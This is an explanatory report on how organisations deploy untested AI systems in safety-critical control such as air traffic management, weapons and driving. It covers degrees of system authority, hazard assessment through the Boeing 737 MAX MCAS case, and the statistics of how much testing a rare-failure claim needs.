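# Deploying untested AI systems in safety-critical operational control

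## What operational control is, and when an AI system counts as untested

Operational control means deciding or carrying out the actions that run a live system, such as routing an aircraft around a storm, opening a valve in a chemical plant, braking a car or firing a weapon. It becomes safety-critical when a wrong or late action can kill or injure people. For decades, people have held this control with help from software that follows rules written by engineers. Organisations are now handing part of it to AI systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. They often do so before anyone knows how the system behaves in rare conditions.

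It is less clear whether a tool that only gives advice takes part in operational control. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company builds SMART, a flight-routing tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using in 2026, denies that his product automates air traffic control. "The machine never makes a decision," he told the interviewer in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes a more useful test in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on them in safety-related work without that check. By that test, a routing tool takes part in control once a busy traffic manager accepts its suggestions without that check.

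### Four degrees of authority

An AI system's authority is what it may do without a person's consent. A system with the lowest degree of authority only advises. SMART, for example, proposes routes. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes the FAA's plan, under which staff review every suggestion before anyone acts on it.

One step up, the system prepares an action and carries it out only once a person approves. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but the operator reportedly makes the final decision to engage or abort. That account comes from a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Approval can become outdated if the situation changes before the system acts, as a hypothetical case in the same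 article shows. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and it is unclear whether the approval still covers a lone tank that may or may not have belonged to it.

A system that acts unless vetoed starts the action itself while a person watches and can stop it. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* gives the example of an aircraft system that reacts to obstacles in the aircraft's path while the flight crew monitors it and can override or disconnect it at any time. If the operator is distracted, this kind of system carries on, whereas one that needs approval does nothing.

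At the highest degree of authority, the system acts alone. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, could find, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Systems with this degree of authority therefore predate modern machine learning, at least for a narrow class of target.

Official schemes divide this range at different points. EASA's concept paper of March 2024, which is guidance for companies seeking approval of machine-learning systems, sets out three levels for AI that supports or makes decisions. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." This definition applies whether or not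 a supervisor can veto the weapon's actions. The comparison below is approximate.

| Degree of authority | What the person does | EASA level | US weapons category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Decides and acts | Level 1 | Semi-autonomous, where the system cues or ranks targets |
| Acts on approval | Decides; the system acts | Level 2 | Semi-autonomous, where the system engages targets an operator selected |
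| Acts unless vetoed | Watches and can intervene | Level 2, or Level 3A if the person supervises remotely | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Acts alone | Nothing during the action | Level 3B | Autonomous |

EASA's guidance first covered Level 3 in a draft released for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The American categories may change too, because the White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026.

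A system's authority depends on both its engineering and its operator's choices. The Altius can fly a whole mission by itself, but according to Just Security, a mixture of system design and standing procedure limits it to acting with human approval. An organisation can therefore give a system more authority by changing its procedures. The US military may be preparing to do something like this. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates the action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would change the human's role from approving actions to vetoing them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

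Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which degree applied in a given case. The maker of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, says a human operator performs its precision strikes. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on Libya that the drone had attacked people there with no data link to an operator. The maker disputes that conclusion.

### Four senses of "untested"

The word "untested" covers several situations. When a new system goes live, critics tend to call it untested while its builders cite hours of trials, and both can be right.

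An AI system is untested in the literal sense if nobody has tested it at all. This is probably uncommon for systems that reach an airport or an army, though it may well be true of a single function or mode that nobody expected to use.

More often, people have tested the system, but in other conditions. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review for an autonomous weapon that has already passed one if its missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. New countermeasures can make the earlier test evidence outdated even when the weapon and the terrain haven't changed.

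A system can also count as untested because its tests covered an earlier version. Substantially changed algorithms are on the Pentagon's list, and even smaller changes made after the first round of operational testing require further tests to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded and to look for new operating states. Whether a change is "substantial" is a matter of judgement, and the organisation that wants to field the system has an interest in how that is decided.

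Finally, a system may have been tested, but outsiders cannot inspect the tests. The union that represents American air traffic controllers said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had no part in designing or testing SMART. When a congressman asked the head of the FAA which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand, he named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. Until the tests are disclosed, regulators, unions and passengers have only the developer's word that such a system is sound. It may be, and disclosure would settle the question without new trials.

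For someone who must approve a deployment, a system is untested if no evidence shows whether this version meets the required failure rate in these conditions. The failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, mile or decision. Requiring evidence at that rate makes the definition demanding. For example, ten thousand hours without an accident provide very little evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million hours.

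A system can count as untested under this definition even when a similar tool has been used extensively. The company behind SMART had already built Flyways AI for airline dispatchers, and KUNR reports that Alaska Airlines and other carriers use it. Daily use by working dispatchers is better evidence than most laboratory trials. But a dispatcher plans one carrier's flights, while SMART looks for the best path for every flight in the country. If one carrier's tool misjudges a storm, some of that carrier's aircraft get poor routes and the rest of the traffic absorbs the disturbance. The same error in a tool that advises on all traffic produces bad suggestions everywhere at once. Nobody has documented an accident of this kind, but airline use could not have shown how often such widespread errors happen or how well people cope with them, because a tool that plans for one carrier cannot produce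 them.

### Why learned components strain conventional assurance

Aviation regulators base their confidence in ordinary software on a method they call development assurance. Engineers break down what the aircraft must do into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, write code to meet those requirements, and test the code against them. An auditor can then check which requirement each line of code meets. A line that meets none reveals a mistake in the process, which the auditor can find without running the program.

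A learned component breaks this chain near the bottom. For example, developers of a vision system that finds runways don't write down what a runway looks like. In supervised learning, they collect images labelled with the correct answer, a cost function measures how far the model's output is from those answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. The images therefore take the place of a detailed written requirement. If none of them shows a runway half covered in snow, a requirement is missing, and there is no document in which a reviewer would notice. EASA therefore wants the assurance effort to shift towards checking that the data is correct, complete and representative, and towards evidence that the trained model performs adequately on inputs that were not used in training.

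Tracing also fails, because a trained model is a large collection of numbers, none of which can be traced to a single requirement. An auditor could read them all and still not know how the model would handle a wet runway at dusk. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open this "black box" far enough to meet all of EASA's objectives, and expects them to address the remaining risk by other means.

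The inputs to an AI system also drift after deployment, as when an airport changes its lighting, an operator fits a different camera, or traffic patterns shift. Conventional software can also go wrong outside the conditions its designers assumed, but those conditions are normally written down. A learned component becomes unreliable where its training data is sparse, and even the people who collected the data can find it hard to tell where that is. EASA lists data drift among the things an authority should ask about both before and after deployment.

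Updating an AI model can invalidate earlier tests. When a programmer fixes an ordinary software fault, colleagues can work out which other parts depend on the changed lines and retest those. Retraining can shift any of the model's parameters, so fixing one fault may change behaviour that earlier tests had cleared. The Department of Defense directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data, which is sensible when the enemy adapts, but it also requires fresh testing after changes. These requirements are in tension, because the faster a force reprograms a weapon, the less time it has to retest it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety argument templates for Britain's defence research laboratory, with separate templates for hazard analysis, safety requirements and the adaptation of a system over time.

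Like learned components, ordinary software has missing requirements, and developers can test a learned component as often as they like. But they lose most of the confidence they used to get from reading the design, which mattered most in rare conditions, where there are few tests. They therefore have to rely more on testing. EASA responded cautiously in 2024. For supervised learning, it would at first accept no learned components at the two highest design assurance levels, which cover the functions whose failure does the most harm. For unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, the highest level it would accept was lower still. EASA also observed that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards AI built on explicit knowledge.

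### Why organisations deploy early

Organisations that deploy untested systems have some good reasons for doing so. The plainest is staff shortage. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, and WWNO reports mandatory overtime and gruelling schedules among those it has. A tool that reduces their workload is appealing, although Dave Riley, a retired controller interviewed by WWNO, doubted that SMART would do much about the shortage itself. Another reason is to reduce delays. According to FedScoop, SMART is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Saving time on every flight is worth a lot in total, but it does not justify even a small rise in the chance of a collision, so the case for deployment depends on showing that no such rise occurs.

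Militaries worry about their rivals. In its revised doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, the Pentagon says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". This argument is stronger than the others in that it leads directly to systems that act alone. A shortage of controllers or a backlog of flights is a reason to bring in a tool soon, but a tool that only advises might be enough. Advice doesn't help if the human is too slow to act on it.

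Human operators get tired and make mistakes, so keeping an AI system out also leaves people exposed to injuries it might have prevented. EASA states that some AI applications demonstrably reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. The Department of Defense reasons similarly about weapons. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, so a weapon that never engages anything does not qualify. It is right to compare an AI system with the human record, but the comparison requires a failure rate for each, and an untested system does not yet have one.

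Some of the missing evidence may be available only from operation, because no simulator reproduces everything that live traffic or a live adversary does. This makes EASA's limits somewhat circular, since the agency keeps learned components out of the most critical functions partly because operational experience is scarce, and promises to revisit the limits once there is more.

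## Setting the system's authority and the failure rate it must meet

Whether an AI system counts as untested depends on the failure rate it must meet, so someone has to set that rate before testing starts. The rate depends on the system's authority. A system that adjusts the cabin lights can fail every week without hurting anyone, but one that can push an airliner's nose down must almost never do so by mistake. Civil aviation engineers work out the rate with a functional hazard assessment, which suits AI fairly well because they start from what the system does for the aircraft and consider its inner workings later.

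### From functions to failure rates

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current American guidance on complying with safety rules that the agency revised the same month in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The revision standardises how manufacturers assess an airliner's systems, from flight controls to engines.

Engineers begin by listing the system's functions. One function of a braking system, for example, is to slow the aircraft after landing. They then ask how each function could fail. The FAA counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures, and dividing malfunctions further is helpful. Brakes might not grip at all (lost), grip on one side only (wrong), come on during take-off (untimely), or grab and release over and over (repeated). Repetition is easy to overlook because each instance can look manageable.

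For each failure, the engineers rate how severely it would affect the aircraft, its crew and everyone else. They allow for the phase of flight, the weather and anything else that could worsen the effect. The severity class then sets the tolerable failure rate.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight extra work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About one in a thousand |
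| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or higher workload, possibly injuries | About one in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About one in ten million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About one in a billion |

A failure with no effect on safety has no required rate. For a failure condition that could cause a fatal accident, the International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from an overall objective of less than one accident per ten million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions, each is allowed a hundredth of that total. An engineer could do the same calculation for a chemical plant, using the plant's own safety objective and number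 of potentially fatal failure conditions.

Suppose a fleet of 2,000 aircraft flies 50,000 hours per aircraft, or 100 million hours in total. A failure at the major limit would happen about 1,000 times, or once for every two aircraft. A failure at the hazardous limit would happen about ten times. A failure at the catastrophic limit would have roughly a one in ten chance of happening at all before the last aircraft retired.

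Besides meeting the required failure rate, a system must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophic one. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is. The FAA also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, so two cameras that feed the same trained model could count as a single point of failure in fog. A catastrophic rating therefore usually forces engineers to add a second sensor or an independent check.

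The scheme needs some adapting to cover AI. Its rates work best for parts that wear out or break. For mistakes in requirements or design, the FAA relies mainly on development assurance, and expects more of it as the possible harm grows. As the previous section explained, development assurance reveals much less about a learned component. An organisation that deploys one therefore has to apply the target rate directly to the component's dangerous outputs, and it is harder to show that these meet the rate than to show that a valve is reliable.

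The FAA lets manufacturers give a failure a lower severity rating if the crew can notice it and limit its effects. Manufacturers must verify that the system gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If specialists judge the warning recognisable and the workload acceptable, the analysis may assume the crew will act correctly, which amounts to giving the crew a failure rate of zero.

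### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX went through an earlier version of this process, and two of the aircraft later crashed. Lion Air flight 610 went down in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was rule-based software with no learned component, so its history is evidence about hazard assessment, not machine learning.

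The most detailed account of MCAS's development is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and judge Boeing harshly, but most of the facts about MCAS come from Boeing's emails and test records or from official investigations.

MCAS was designed to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it to act only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, and let MCAS act at lower speeds too, which meant it could operate in a much wider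 range of conditions.

After a change like this, engineers should restart the assessment. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the expansion to low speeds. Reviewers who relied on those documents were therefore assessing a less powerful system than the one Boeing was building.

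Boeing had already built a more limited version for a military tanker. According to the House committee, that version moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. It used at least two sensors, and the pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

The most dangerous MCAS failure was activating when nothing was wrong. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The 737 MAX has two, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When another engineer asked the following June what would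 happen if the reading was faulty, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not shut down in either crash.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly. During a test flight in June 2016, it counteracted a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft (set the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the controls). One engineer noticed that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but didn't consider this a safety problem. Attendees at a review meeting that month decided against a redesign to handle faulty sensor readings. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one. But Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations that the pilot did not counter, the control column became too heavy to move.

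Boeing's severity rating depended on how pilots reacted. The company assumed they would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the trim motor keeps running, and respond within four seconds. When Boeing tried this in a simulator in 2012, one pilot reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked the test pilots whether to call the failure hazardous or "step up to catastrophic", since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough.

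Boeing kept the hazardous rating in its internal documents, on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked as a team. The rating was based only on tests of tight turns known as wind-up turns, and according to the documents, nobody had assessed recovery from a dive. Boeing recorded the ten-second result six times between 2015 and 2018, in almost the same words before and after it expanded the system's authority. The House committee found no sign that anyone had passed the result to the FAA.

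In March 2016, on the day Boeing's managers approved the expansion, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. An FAA official who did not know about the expansion agreed. Boeing was now relying on pilots to respond within seconds to a system their manual no longer mentioned.

### What the two crews faced

On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and caused false airspeed and altitude readings. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. On the Ethiopian flight, it activated four times. Boeing had already described MCAS to airlines in a message sent 12 days after the first crash, but this written information was not enough to save the second aircraft.

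A simple runaway stabiliser sets off fewer alarms at once. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had not evaluated all the alerts that could accompany an unwanted activation. Boeing's simulator tests did not show how pilots would choose between procedures when several warnings were active at the same time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned the underlying guidance, because it found no studies to support the FAA's figures for how quickly pilots recognise and react to a malfunction.

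Boeing's assessment therefore underrated the severity of an unwanted activation. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct it promptly, so it gave a rating too low to require a second sensor. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have ruled out the single-sensor design, however reliable the sensor was. Boeing compounded the error by treating repeated activations, and the growing loss of control they caused, as a single event that pilots could correct.

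The MAX fleet's record also fell far short of the target for catastrophic failures, which is one per billion flight hours. At that rate, two such crashes would take about two billion hours on average. Even a thousand aircraft flying day and night from May 2017, when the MAX entered service, to March 2019 would have logged only about 16 million hours.

Better paperwork alone might not have caught the error. A draft FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had met all the certification requirements, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The House committee thought the same draft implied that the assumptions about pilot reaction times were faulty. If both are right, a manufacturer could follow the rules and still rely on a safeguard that did not work.

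### Counting on a response that nobody has measured

Boeing's mistake is a general one: it counted a person's prompt response as a safeguard without measuring how often people respond promptly. A simple formula shows how much can depend on this:

accident rate = rate of dangerous faults × share of faults that people fail to correct in time

Suppose a sensor fault triggers a dangerous action once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the accident rate at one in a billion flight hours, crews would have to correct all but one in 10,000 of these faults. If they miss one in ten, the accident rate is one in a million, a thousand times the target. In the simulator test that Boeing's engineer described in 2012, one of two pilots was too slow. In service, investigators examined three flights on which MCAS activated wrongly, and the crew landed safely on one of them. These samples are too small for a good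 estimate, but they are very hard to reconcile with a miss rate of one in 10,000.

The FAA does not ask for the probability that a crew will fail to respond, because a crew's response depends on training, fatigue, the weather and other alarms, and a precise number could give false confidence. But without that number, the analysis proceeds as if the crew never fails. Giving crews no credit would also be wrong, since one Lion Air crew saved the aircraft the day before the first 737 MAX crash. A sensible compromise is to rate the severity of the system failure twice, once assuming the crew responds promptly and once assuming it does not respond. If the two ratings differ, the lower one needs evidence from ordinary operators under realistic conditions.

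Regulators have moved partway towards this. The NTSB called for more robust ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. The FAA's 2024 guidance follows an instruction from Congress to emphasise documenting pilot response times. It tells applicants to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and warns them not to use crew action in place of sound design. But it still lets specialists decide by judgement whether the crew's response will be good enough, with simulator or flight tests only where a complex situation seems to need them.

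### Assessing an AI tool that only advises

The same method works for a tool with the lowest degree of authority, such as a hypothetical AI tool that suggests turns to an air traffic controller to keep arriving aircraft safely apart. The controller may ignore any suggestion and gives all instructions to the pilots. The severity classes for aircraft do not formally apply to such a tool, but they are a reasonable starting point.

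| How the advice fails | If the controller notices in time | If the controller does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lost: suggestions stop | Minor in light traffic, major in heavy traffic | Hazardous, if the controller takes silence to mean that no turn is needed |
| Wrong: a turn towards another aircraft | Minor | Catastrophic, if nothing else prevents a collision |
| Untimely: a correct turn that arrives too late | Minor or major | Hazardous or catastrophic |
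| Repeated: a rejected turn keeps coming back | Major, because of the distraction | Catastrophic, if the controller eventually accepts it |

These ratings are illustrative, but they show that the severity of bad advice depends mostly on what the controller does with it. The ratings in the middle column are justified only if controllers can reject bad advice and actually do. To do so, they need time, an independent source of information and the skill to spot the error. Even then, they may treat a suggestion almost as a command because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

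The formula for MCAS extends to this tool. Suppose the tool manages 20 aircraft at a time, so each hour of operation covers 20 flight hours. If the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the tool may contribute to at most one collision in 50 million hours of operation. Suppose also that other protections, such as collision warnings in the cockpit, prevent 99 of every 100 collisions that would otherwise follow from an accepted bad turn. Controllers may then accept a dangerous suggestion at most once in 500,000 hours. If the tool makes 50 suggestions an hour, that is at most one accepted dangerous suggestion for every 25 million suggestions it makes.

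| Share of dangerous suggestions that controllers reject | Tolerable rate of dangerous suggestions |
|---|---|
| 99% | One in 250,000 |
| 50% | One in 12.5 million |
| None | One in 25 million |

The rejection rate changes the requirement by a factor of up to 100 and changes how much testing the developer needs. A developer who assumes that controllers catch 99% of dangerous errors, when they catch half, will aim for an error rate 50 times too high.

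Only the rate at which controllers reject dangerous suggestions belongs in the calculation. Controllers might turn down a fifth of all suggestions because they prefer a different sequence, yet accept nearly every dangerous one because it looks plausible. Since dangerous suggestions should be rare, a developer can't learn much about this rate by counting rejections in normal use, and would have to insert realistic errors in a simulator.

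The calculation also treats the tool's errors and the controller's misses as independent, which they may not be. A thunderstorm can create conditions that were rare in the tool's training data while leaving the controller too busy to check its suggestions, so both safeguards can fail together. The FAA's rule about single failures covers equipment and not people's mistakes, but its reasoning applies here. The organisation should not count the tool and the controller as two separate safeguards if one storm can defeat both.

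### Why advisory tools still need a safety target

An advisory tool needs a safety target even when a qualified person makes every decision and takes responsibility for it. Making a controller legally responsible for a decision does not give them more time to check it. Controllers did the job before the tool arrived, but they do not keep working exactly as before, because people adjust to a tool that is usually right. They may stop looking for conflicts it has not flagged, and may have less practice at working without it when it goes down.

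Aviation regulators already reject this argument for devices on board an aircraft. The FAA applies its safety assessment rules to stall warnings, even though they move no control surface. It treats a failure to alert the crew to a fault as a major failure unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, which implies a limit of about one in 100,000 flight hours. Manufacturers must also assess false alerts, because even advice can confuse a crew. On the Lion Air flight, a false stall warning added to the confusion in which the crew had to identify the real problem.

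A system needs to be assessed even if an aircraft could fly without it, because severity depends on what happens when the system goes wrong. The FAA points out that an automatic flight system is not required but can cause a catastrophe, while some required equipment can cause only minor failures.

Some advisory tools don't need a failure-rate target. If a tool suggests routes only to save fuel, and an independent system checks every route for conflicts before anyone flies it, a bad suggestion may waste fuel without affecting safety. An assessment could then conclude that no target is necessary. The independent check has to be real, however, and would need its own target. EASA's test for formal qualification allows a similar exception.

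If a developer cannot show that a tool meets its target, the organisation can reduce the tool's authority. For example, it could switch the tool off in storms, or let it suggest only turns that a simpler program has already checked for conflicts. The organisation should also repeat the assessment whenever people's reliance on the tool changes, because an advisory tool can gain authority as busy staff gradually stop checking its suggestions. This can happen without a recorded design decision like the one Boeing made when it expanded the authority of MCAS.

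## Working out how much testing a rare-failure claim needs

Once an organisation has set a tolerable failure rate, it has to find out whether the system meets it. The most direct way is to run the system in realistic conditions and count the dangerous failures. If they are rare, the count will usually be zero, so the tester needs to know how long a run without failures must last to be good evidence that the system meets the tolerable rate.

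### From a failure rate to a test length

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn), which shrinks as the run gets longer. If the tester picks n so that this chance is 5%, a system with a failure rate of λ or worse would get through at most one time in 20. Statisticians then say that a clean run gives 95% confidence that the rate is below λ. For any level of confidence C, the tester sets e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

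n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the test length is 3 divided by the failure rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same rule for distance driven and shows that the 3 becomes 9.2 at 99.99% confidence. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.99% therefore only about triples the test length, while a failure rate ten times lower requires a test ten times longer.

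Applied to the aviation limits from the previous section, the formula gives these test lengths:

| Severity | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for ten aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | One in a thousand | 3,000 | 12 days |
| Major | One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
| Hazardous | One in ten million | 30 million | 342 years |
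| Catastrophic | One in a billion | 3 billion | 34,200 years |

A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 342,000 years to complete the 3 billion hours in the last row. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours, and with two failures it rises to 6.3 billion.

The formula works for decisions as well as hours. In the previous section, controllers could accept at most one dangerous suggestion in every 25 million the arrivals tool made. If they rejected none of its dangerous suggestions, the developer would need 75 million suggestions in a row without a dangerous one, which is 1.5 million hours of operation at 50 suggestions an hour. If controllers rejected 99% of them, 750,000 suggestions would be enough, and ten controller positions could produce those in about two months, but the developer would first need good evidence that controllers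 reject that many.

### Why debugging and faster testing do not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

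Testing can still take too long even if a developer fixes each fault as it appears and extrapolates the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years before the 23rd fault appeared. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

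Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first and the remaining faults, which rarely cause failures, take longer to find. In the command and control system they analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

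Running tests faster than real time helps if the system makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their target would take 1.3 years of testing for a system that receives one input a day and 1.1 million years for a flight-control computer that receives ten inputs a second. Slow planning tools can therefore benefit, but someone still has to judge whether each answer was right, which can take far longer than producing it. The fast tests also have to run in simulation, whose limits the next section covers.

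Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate such low failure rates in complex software, even by combining test results with other evidence. They thought engineers could often make accurate predictions for modest targets, though. Ashmore (2014) goes a little further in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case and that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These positions are compatible because, as the table of test lengths shows, a determined manufacturer could test directly for the major limit but not for the two stricter ones.

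### Miles without a death

Cars have a less demanding target than airliners because human drivers kill people fairly often. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. According to a RAND Corporation study, an autonomous car must drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

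The car would have to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles, so a car exactly as safe would fail the test 19 times out of 20. A car ten times safer would still fail about one time in four.

Once deaths occur in testing, the tester has to compare two death rates, which takes far more miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports RAND's estimate that a car 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 4.97 billion miles to show that it is safer. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the safer car about 43. That difference of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck at 95% confidence.

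### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation counts only road miles, so it leaves out other evidence of safety, such as a sound design or a thoroughly checked emergency braking system. Bayesian methods can include that evidence. The assessor writes down what they believe about the failure rate before the test, called the prior, and then updates it with the results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve. When failures are rare, testing produces too little data to correct the curve, and this arbitrary choice can determine the result.

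Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking the assessor only for what they can defend, and then assuming the least favourable prior that fits. Zhao and colleagues apply it to cars like this:

1. The assessor chooses an engineering goal that is stricter than the claim. Here the claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, and the goal is a death rate 100 times lower.
2. The assessor states how confident they are, before any road test, that the car meets the goal. Suppose they are 90% confident.
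3. The assessor sets a floor, which is a death rate no car could beat because tyres burst and engines fail. Zhao and colleagues use one death in a million billion miles.
4. Infinitely many priors fit these three statements. The assessor uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. If nobody has died, this prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate. A car in that second position is too dangerous to approve, but safe enough to have the best chance of surviving a long test by luck.
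5. The assessor applies Bayes' theorem. Every mile without a death makes the dangerous car a slightly worse explanation of the record than the safe one.

If p is the death rate in the claim, ε is the goal and θ is the prior confidence, the distance needed without a death is:

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

If the required confidence is 95% and the prior confidence is 90%, the bracketed term is 19 × 1/9, or about 2.1. Dividing its logarithm, 0.75, by the difference between the two death rates gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The table shows how strongly the required mileage depends on the prior. Zhao and colleagues report the first and third rows, and the other two follow from the formula.

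| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The reduction in test miles comes entirely from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs no road test to be 95% sure that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% sure that it is 100 times safer has to ask for more miles than RAND does. No distance will support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has offered no reason to believe one.

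Conservative Bayesian inference requires far more testing if people die during the test. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, and suppose that 43 people die during testing. Other methods then require 5 to 6.4 billion miles to support the claim, while conservative Bayesian inference requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. This is because the least favourable prior changes with the evidence. After deaths, it places the 90% at the lowest possible failure rate, where even one death would be extremely unlikely, so each death counts heavily against the idea that the car is safe.

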